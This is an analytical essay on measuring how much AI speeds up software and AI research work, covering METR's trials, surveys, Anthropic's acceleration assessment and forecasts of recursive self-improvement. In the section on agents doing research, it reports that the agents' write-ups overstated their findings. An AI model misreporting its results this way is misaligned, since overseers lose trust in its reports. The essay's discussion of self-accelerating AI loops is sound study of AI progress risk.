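Early trials gave every participant the same task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, and some could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code. Becker and colleagues report that those with Copilot took 56% less time, which makes them 2.3 times as fast. But the exercise is unlike most software work, and it probably resembles much of the text the model learned from.

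Becker and colleagues at METR tested AI on real work by recruiting 16 experienced developers who had contributed to their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, averaging about two hours each. For nearly all of the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so access to AI could not affect how they defined it. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

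The trial measured the percentage change in completion time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers took 19% longer with AI, so they worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

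Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence on the rest. They did not conclude that AI was useless to other programmers, who may know their projects less well or work to looser standards. The tools in the trial are also now long out of date.

The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more for today's figures, because most later evidence on uplift relies on similar impressions. The 20% cut in time they perceived would mean working 1.25 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

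### The trial that developers didn't want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February, with a warning that they were unreliable:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
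| Ten who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| New recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the new data as suggesting that recent models speed developers up materially. That claim is stronger than the raw estimates support, and it depends on a judgment about the direction of the trial's bias.

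METR has good reasons to think the true gain was larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

Leaving even one task out of a trial can hide most of the gain from AI. For example, a developer might have ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a speed-up of 1.9 times, but a trial that leaves out the tenth task would show no speed-up.

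METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably increased the number of refusals, so it can't attribute all of them to better AI. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on one task while an agent ran on another, which made it hard to report how long each had taken.

METR listed several ways to redesign the study. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning each person to AI or no AI for the whole study would stop them from picking tasks to suit the condition, but even more people might refuse to join. METR could also go back to giving everyone the same task, which would remove the choice of tasks but make the work less realistic.

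### One task, two models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, takes the last of these approaches and also avoids asking anyone to work without AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data).

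People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6. The headline speed-up of 1.8 times is 8 divided by 4.4.

This comparison is cleaner than the second trial because participants could not choose the task or the model, but it is also narrow. A computer can score how much faster a program runs, and agents tend to be good at work that can be scored this way. The speed-up might be smaller on tasks with no clear measure of success. It also counts only active human time, so it leaves out the cost of running the models and any time they worked while the person did something else.

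A ratio of times can also make a small difference in results look large. Suppose people with the older model cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 30 in their first four hours, and only to 29 in the next four. If people with a newer model reached 29 minutes after 4.4 hours, they would count as 1.8 times faster, even though the older group's script would be only about a minute slower at that point. The practical gain depends on how much people usually achieve in those last hours.

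METR published the pilot as a research note, a format for unpolished work that gets less review than its main research. The pilot is better evidence that the method works than that people are generally 1.8 times faster with Fable 5.

### When Fable 5 disappeared

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub who had been using the model. Most switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

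Hua compared Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. When Fable 5 was available, the share of its users' pull requests that were merged (accepted into the project) within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of −1.4 to +4.3.

But the merge rate had almost no room to rise. In the week before the model upgrades that Hua also studied, developers who were about to switch got 94.5% of their pull requests merged. Five out of six had all of theirs merged, so no model could have raised their rate. Developers had merged their own pull requests in 95% of the 2,019 cases that Hua examined more closely, so the rate mostly measures whether developers accept their own work.

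The number of merged pull requests has no such ceiling. Over six upgrades within Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet families, developers who switched to the new model merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who did not, with an interval of −4.9% to +10.2%. This is fairly strong evidence against a large first-week jump in merged pull requests. It is weaker evidence about the value of the work, because developers with a better model may attempt larger or harder changes, and the count treats all pull requests equally.

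Hua's result doesn't contradict METR's pilot, because someone who finishes a fixed task in 4.4 hours instead of eight may spend the rest of the day on testing, on a more ambitious version or on something other than code.

### Reconstructing the time from transcripts

METR (2026) estimated uplift without a trial, using 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from January by seven of its technical staff. A language model read a compressed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. Dividing that estimate by the time the staff member actually spent gave a time savings factor between about 1.5 and 13, depending on the person.

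Deng treats these factors as soft upper bounds. Deng could check only 34 of the model's estimates against people's own. They were usually within a factor of two or three, but most of the errors were overestimates. The other half of the ratio, the time spent, is uncertain too. Deng counted ten-minute windows in which the user typed at least one message, so half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing would add nothing.

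The larger problem is work that nobody would have done without AI. One person looked back at eight pull requests and judged that about 3.5 were such work. These accounted for 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand. If they were worth nothing, a time savings factor of 4 would fall to 2.1. They are worth something, so the gain in value is between 2.1 and 4.

Epoch AI gives the same warning about its estimates for engineers who work on OpenAI's Codex. Without AI, these engineers would have built less, or built things differently, rather than writing all the same code by hand.

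Transcripts capture the gain from running several agents at once, which a trial can miss if it times one task at a time. The person with the highest time-savings factor had at least 2.3 main agents active on average, while the others had between 1.05 and 1.5. But people may give the extra agents less important jobs, so the value of their work may rise less than the amount they get done.

### Asking people

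Surveys are cheap and can cover any kind of work, but respondents have to remember how long a task took and estimate how long it would have taken without AI. Even the developers in the 2025 trial, who had just finished the work, misjudged whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about value in three ways. The median answers for early 2026 ranged from 1.4x to 2x, so wording alone can account for a good part of the difference between two surveys.

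Scientists surveyed for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that the survey covered 637 researchers in the US and the UK. For someone with a 40-hour week, saving seven hours means doing in 40 hours what would have taken 47 without AI, an uplift of about 1.2 times.

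The scientists mostly spent the saved time on research, but they also reported that they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and spent a lot of time checking AI output. A respondent who forgets to subtract the checking time will overstate the time saved. If a laboratory can't test hypotheses any faster, extra hypotheses may lead to few additional discoveries.

Self-reports for the whole workforce are much lower. Marginal Revolution's *AI-assisted time saved at work so far* (2025) quotes a paper by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, in which respondents reported savings equal to 1.4% of all work hours, or about 34 minutes in a 40-hour week. The paper also found that people used AI for only 1% to 5% of their hours. If the figure was 3%, then out of every 100 hours worked, the three hours spent using AI would have taken 4.4 hours without it. People would have done those tasks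 about 1.5 times as fast, but saved only 1.4% of their hours overall.

### From task speed to overall speed

If a share *f* of the work becomes *g* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*g*)

If the tasks that take up 60% of a job's time become five times faster, the whole job becomes about 1.9 times faster. In a ten-hour job, those tasks shrink from six hours to 1.2 while the rest still takes four, for a total of 5.2 hours. If those tasks became ten times faster, the whole job would be about 2.2 times faster, and even if they took no time, it would be only 2.5 times faster.

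Here *f* must be a share of the time the work took before AI. In an example from Deng's note, a researcher spends four hours coding, four times as fast as without AI, and four hours in meetings, for a total uplift of 2.5 times. That is right for the new mix of work, since the day's output would have taken 20 hours (16 + 4) without AI. But if the researcher also spent half of each day coding before AI, the old eight hours of work now take five (1 + 4), and the uplift is 1.6 times.

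People rarely keep the old mix, because it makes sense to do more of whatever has become cheap. In a July note for METR (2026), Kwa uses a standard economic formula that allows for this:

*U* = (β*g*^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

*U* is the researcher's overall uplift, β is the share of time that went on coding before AI, and *g* is how much faster coding has become. The elasticity σ describes how easily extra code can make up for less of everything else. At σ = 0 it can't, and the formula gives the same answer as the simple calculation. At σ = 1 the formula becomes *U* = *g*^β. For β = 60% and *g* = 5:

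| Elasticity σ | Overall uplift |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9x |
| 0.5 | 2.2x |
| 1 | 2.6x |
| 2 | 3.4x |

Nobody knows the right elasticity for AI research, so Kwa tries a range.

According to METR, Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa argues from this figure that the uplift is plausibly above 2. If σ = 1, people keep spending the same share of their time on coding, so eight times the code means they code eight times faster. The uplift is then 8^β, where β is the share of their time that coding took before AI, and it exceeds 2 if β is more than a third.

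If σ = 0 and β = 60%, however, output of every kind could grow at most 2.5-fold, so code could not grow eightfold. Either the mix of work has changed a lot or much of the new code does less per line. In the second case, Kwa's estimate is too high.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. They note that gains in some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. At AI companies, a researcher's uplift is likewise different from the speed of AI progress, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to estimate.

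### Putting the results on one chart

Someone who wanted an uplift curve could be tempted to collect the published multipliers and draw a line through them:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot trial, published 2023 | One set exercise, with and without AI | 2.3x speed |
| Open-source trial, early 2025 | Developers' own tasks, with and without AI | 0.84x speed |
| Its successor, from August 2025 | The same, for ten returning developers | 1.22x speed |
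| Transcripts, January 2026 | Work given to Claude Code, against a model's estimate | 1.5x to 13x time savings |
| Technical workers, early 2026 | Their own impression | 1.4x to 2x value |
| Scientists, 2026 | Their own impression, for a 40-hour week | about 1.2x speed |
| Fixed-task pilot, November 2026 | Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 | 1.8x speed |

The line would fall by more than half between the first two rows, although AI improved greatly in those years, because the first study used a beginner's exercise and the second used mature projects that the developers knew well. Later rises and falls are just as likely to come from a change in the people, tasks or measure.

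The last row isn't comparable with the others because its baseline is another model. The two models came out about four months apart. Repeating a gain of 1.8 times every four months would multiply speed nearly sixfold in a year, and none of the other studies shows anything close to that for people's work as a whole.

METR's ten returning developers provide the closest thing to a real trend. Their result and the original one imply that AI's effect on speed improved by a factor of 1.45 between the trials. If both intervals are 95% intervals and the two estimates are independent, the range for that factor is roughly 1.05 to 2.0. So the improvement is probably real, and the missing tasks suggest it was larger than measured. But the first estimate covers all 16 developers, while the second covers only the ten who returned, at a third of the original pay.

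Repeating the fixed-task design, with the previous model included in every round, could produce a better curve. If Fable 5 is 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 and its successor is 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5, the successor would be 2.7 times as fast as Opus 4.6 on that task. Each round would need new participants, since the old ones would have learned the task, and errors would accumulate across rounds. If each comparison were uncertain by a factor of 1.2, a chain of five would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.5. Like benchmarks, the task would also stop being useful once agents could finish it with almost no help, because there would be almost no human time left to save. METR would then have to link the curve to a harder task.

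## Faster progress and the inference to self-improvement

At an AI company, the work that AI speeds up includes building the next AI. A steeper capability curve can therefore look like a sign that AI has begun to improve itself, and that progress will keep accelerating on its own. Four claims lie between the curve and that conclusion:

1. Progress has sped up.
2. AI assistance caused much of the speed-up.
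3. More capable models give more assistance.
4. The extra assistance outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress, so the loop keeps accelerating without more chips or staff.

A steeper curve is evidence that progress has sped up, provided the scores of old and new models are comparable. Crediting AI with the speedup requires an estimate of how fast the developer would have progressed without it. That estimate takes records of the developer's computing power, hiring and experiments, or a trial that withholds AI from some teams. To show that more capable models give more help, someone has to compare the help that weaker and stronger models give on the same kind of work. Whether AI-driven improvement of AI can sustain itself depends on how much more research each further gain takes, and on whether researchers run out of computing power to test their ideas.

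### Other causes of a steeper curve

Capability curves have steepened before with little help from AI. The post *METR Time Horizons* points out that METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) both began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so the agents of that time could have done very little AI research, and something else must have caused most of the speed-up.

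Revenue growth is one possible explanation for faster progress. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. More revenue pays for more chips and researchers. This is also a feedback loop, since better models bring in more customers, but its speed depends on how quickly suppliers can build chips and data centres.

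Training that concentrates on tasks a program can check is another candidate, because it can raise scores even if research goes no faster.

A longer time horizon also does not measure how much an agent helps. In the January note for METR, Kwa argues that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out. Converting horizons into research speed would require detailed records of how long people spend prompting agents, waiting for them, checking their output and writing code by hand.

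### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Separating these causes requires data that companies rarely share, but METR had an unusual amount of it for the assessment it published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

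Anthropic gave the team training metrics, figures for computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The team plotted each of these models at the date when most Anthropic employees could start using it. An outsider who watches only public releases would miss these models, even though Anthropic may already be using them to build their successors.

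Most of the team concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

Readers can check only part of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR's team had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with full access might have reached a different conclusion.

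### How firm the factor of two is

The main public evidence of faster progress is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. They stretch or compress the scale at the difficult end, where the newest models are.

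The estimated speedup also depends on the date chosen for the change. In April, when Claude Mythos Preview was its newest model, Anthropic estimated that growth had become 1.86 times as fast if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it came with the next Opus model, 4.6. Few models came after the later date, so one very good model had a large effect on the slope.

A single jump can also look like a lasting change in the rate of progress. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one year a company trains an unusually large model that adds an extra 8 points. Progress that year is about 1.5 times as fast as usual, but the next year's gain may be back to 15 points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos and no other change. (RSI stands for recursive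 self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The scores of newer internal models make a single jump a much less likely explanation, because they continue along the steeper line.

They don't rule out a jump together with a smaller change of pace. On the forum LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched the points quite well.

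The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so including them could hide part of a real speed-up.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
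|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9x (interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| A jump at Mythos, then a steeper line (dprkay) | 1.63x after the jump |
| METR's overall judgment, with the redacted evidence | about 2x (1.3x to 3x plausible) |

All of these analyses show some speed-up, so the public data are fairly good evidence that progress has become faster. They are much weaker evidence that the pace has doubled, and only for tasks with clear answers.

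### The case for crediting AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

METR is confident that it can rule out faster growth in computing power as a rival explanation for the faster progress. The computing power that Anthropic uses to train its models did not grow faster than before, a point that Lorica (2026) also emphasises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The interviews suggested a plausible way that AI could have sped up the work. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. But another said hiring was probably the biggest cause, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the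 speed-up came from AI. METR's other reasons are redacted.

Ruling out training compute leaves the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

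Here labour includes the work of people and AI. If both inputs triple, software progress becomes three times as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the rise on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI explains less than half of the acceleration.

This changes the attribution more than it contradicts METR. If Anthropic bought extra compute because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI was still an indirect cause. But the distinction matters for a self-sustaining loop, because a company can't add chips as easily as it can run more copies of a program. Tadepalli's argument also starts from Anthropic's incentives, so records of how much compute the company actually used for experiments could strengthen or refute the argument.

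### Anthropic's threshold

A factor of two has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

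In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

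With an uncertainty this large, nobody could tell whether 1.97 was above or below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

METR (2026) had also objected to an earlier report. In May, it reviewed the February version and found that the staff survey Anthropic cited was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR also criticised the argument for overlooking that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

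In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. The company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, reading METR's assessment a few days earlier, thought the observed acceleration was already enough.

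### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra also works out what a doubling of progress would imply about the people doing the research. Progress comes partly from training models with more computing power and partly from better software, which gets more ability out of the same computing power. If only the software side speeds up, it has to more than double for overall progress to double. With *s* as the share of ordinary progress that comes from growing training compute, software progress has to become

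(2 − *s*)/(1 − *s*)

times as fast. That is 2.5 times if *s* is a third and 3 times if *s* is a half, which matches Cotra's range. Because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain, she continues with a range of 2 to 3.

Software progress requires both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and compute for experiments does not grow any faster, speeding up software progress by 2 to 3 times requires labour to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to around 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so staying at the new pace takes more and more labour.

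In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees voted by emoji on how much the best internal model sped them up, and the average answer was about 12 times. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged their own speed, and an emoji vote is a less careful measurement than that trial.

Other estimates from 2026 are much lower. Kwa's July estimate for METR, based on Anthropic's code output, puts the speed-up from coding agents alone at about 2.8 if coding used to take half of researchers' time. With *s* at a third, Cotra's formula turns that into overall progress only about 1.45 times as fast. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guessed that the true speed-up of labour was about 1.55, and estimated that even a fourfold speed-up would make AI progress only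 1.75 times as fast.

If AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's progress, either the uplift its researchers get from AI grew several-fold within about half a year or the earlier estimates of that uplift were far too low. Alternatively, METR may be overstating AI's contribution. If Tadepalli is right, extra experiment compute accounts for some of the faster progress, which leaves less uplift to explain.

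### When the loop sustains itself

A loop in which AI speeds up research does not have to accelerate forever. Research also gets harder, because the easiest improvements come first.

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips. Research efficiency is the amount of research the AI can do on those chips, so doubling it doubles the effective workforce. The first doubling takes 12 months. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, a workforce twice as large finishes it in 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months. If it takes 2.5 times as much work, the same workforce needs 15 months.

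| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2.5 times | 12 months | 15 months | 18.8 months | 23.4 months |

Progress accelerates only if each doubling of research efficiency takes less than a doubling of effort. In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit into 48 months, though physical limits would stop the doublings well before then.

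The table assumes that twice the labour produces twice the research. If experiments also need computing power, and the amount available stays fixed, twice the labour might produce only √2 (about 1.4) times as much research, as in Cotra's formula. The second doubling in the top row would then take 12.7 months instead of nine, and the loop would slow down even though ideas were no harder to find.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links and asks what METR's findings reveal about each:

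- **From capability to research labour.** If METR is right, about two years' worth of ordinary progress on the index produced a large amount of extra labour. Davidson now considers this link much stronger than before.
- **From labour to total research effort.** Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. It doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
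- **From research effort to capability.** Some of the speed-up seems to have come from progress becoming easier to make. Davidson raises the estimate for this link a little.

If AI did not supply the extra labour, the faster progress must have another explanation. It could come from a stronger link between effort and capability, or from more hiring and more compute for experiments. If hiring and compute explain it, METR's findings would be much weaker evidence for a self-sustaining loop.

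METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident. Anthropic redacted its analysis of several bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that a self-accelerating loop has become more likely but is far from certain. Even without one, full automation could make progress much faster than it is now.

### Forecasts that assume feedback

People who expect the self-improvement loop to accelerate get very short timelines. Cotra writes that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz also thinks that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. METR's result did not surprise him, but he was surprised that it surprised others, such as Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

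The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecaster in the group who expected the fastest progress had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029.

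Lifland and colleagues translate METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive simulation had put the probability of this acceleration below 4%. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027.

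Keeping only the runs that match is a reasonable way to update a forecast if the simulation is basically right. But a result this unlikely under the simulation is also evidence that something in it is wrong, and the remaining runs may match for the wrong reasons. When Lifland and colleagues also required an acceleration of 1.2 times in May, the forecasts moved later. They looked for the simulation's mistake and reached no firm conclusion. Several simpler extrapolations that leave out feedback gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028, so the early forecast doesn't depend on the simulation alone, but those methods rely on recent growth rates or on employees' reports of their own uplift.

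Small assumptions about how time horizons will grow have similarly large effects. Kwa notes that an earlier version of the group's forecast included a parameter for how the difficulty of each doubling changes. Changing that parameter alone could move the predicted date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to determine its value.

Going from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon to the 125 years of work that some forecasters associate with automated programming takes about 12.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the total is 45 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is about 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, it is about 84 months. Over the first three doublings, the faster and slower paths each differ from the constant one by only about a month, which is too little to detect in data as noisy as METR's.

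### Giving agents the research itself

Some researchers have tested directly whether agents can do AI research. These tests are evidence about the self-improvement loop because fully automating it requires agents to do the work that people still do.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. The agents did not know the human method and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their findings, which would be a serious problem for a company that used such reports to choose its next experiments.

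Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Their training data already included the human method, so their improvement may reflect recall as much as invention. A fair repeat of the test would need a method that people discovered after the training data ended.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), used a more open task. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. The post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains why benchmarks could miss this failure. Most benchmarks give agents narrow tasks with easily verified answers, while a research project also involves deciding what to try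 and what the results mean.

These tests cover only three research problems, and a paper's authors may be hard to satisfy when someone else answers their question. The agents also used models that were older or weaker than the best ones Anthropic had internally by October. On the other side, METR's assessment rests largely on redacted evidence, covers one company and measures progress mainly on tasks with checkable answers.

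The findings are compatible if agents do most of the engineering while people choose the questions and judge the results. Brinsa says METR mainly describes AI helping people, with early signs of more independent work in some parts of model training. That kind of help can speed up progress a great deal even if a company couldn't leave the agents to do research alone.

Cotra's tenfold figure is harder to reconcile with this division of labour. Researchers can become ten times faster at their old mix of work only if the parts that AI doesn't speed up took at most a tenth of their time. Epoch AI has published a list that could help test this, which divides AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. If someone added to the list the hours researchers spend on each task, and repeated the ratings with every new model, it would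 show how much work still depends on people.

Researchers may also need less judgment if they can try more ideas, which Anthropic's employees say they now do. Someone who can test fifty ideas in a week doesn't have to be as good at picking the best five. But each test takes computing power, so if progress comes to depend on this kind of search, the supply of chips will limit the self-improvement loop sooner.
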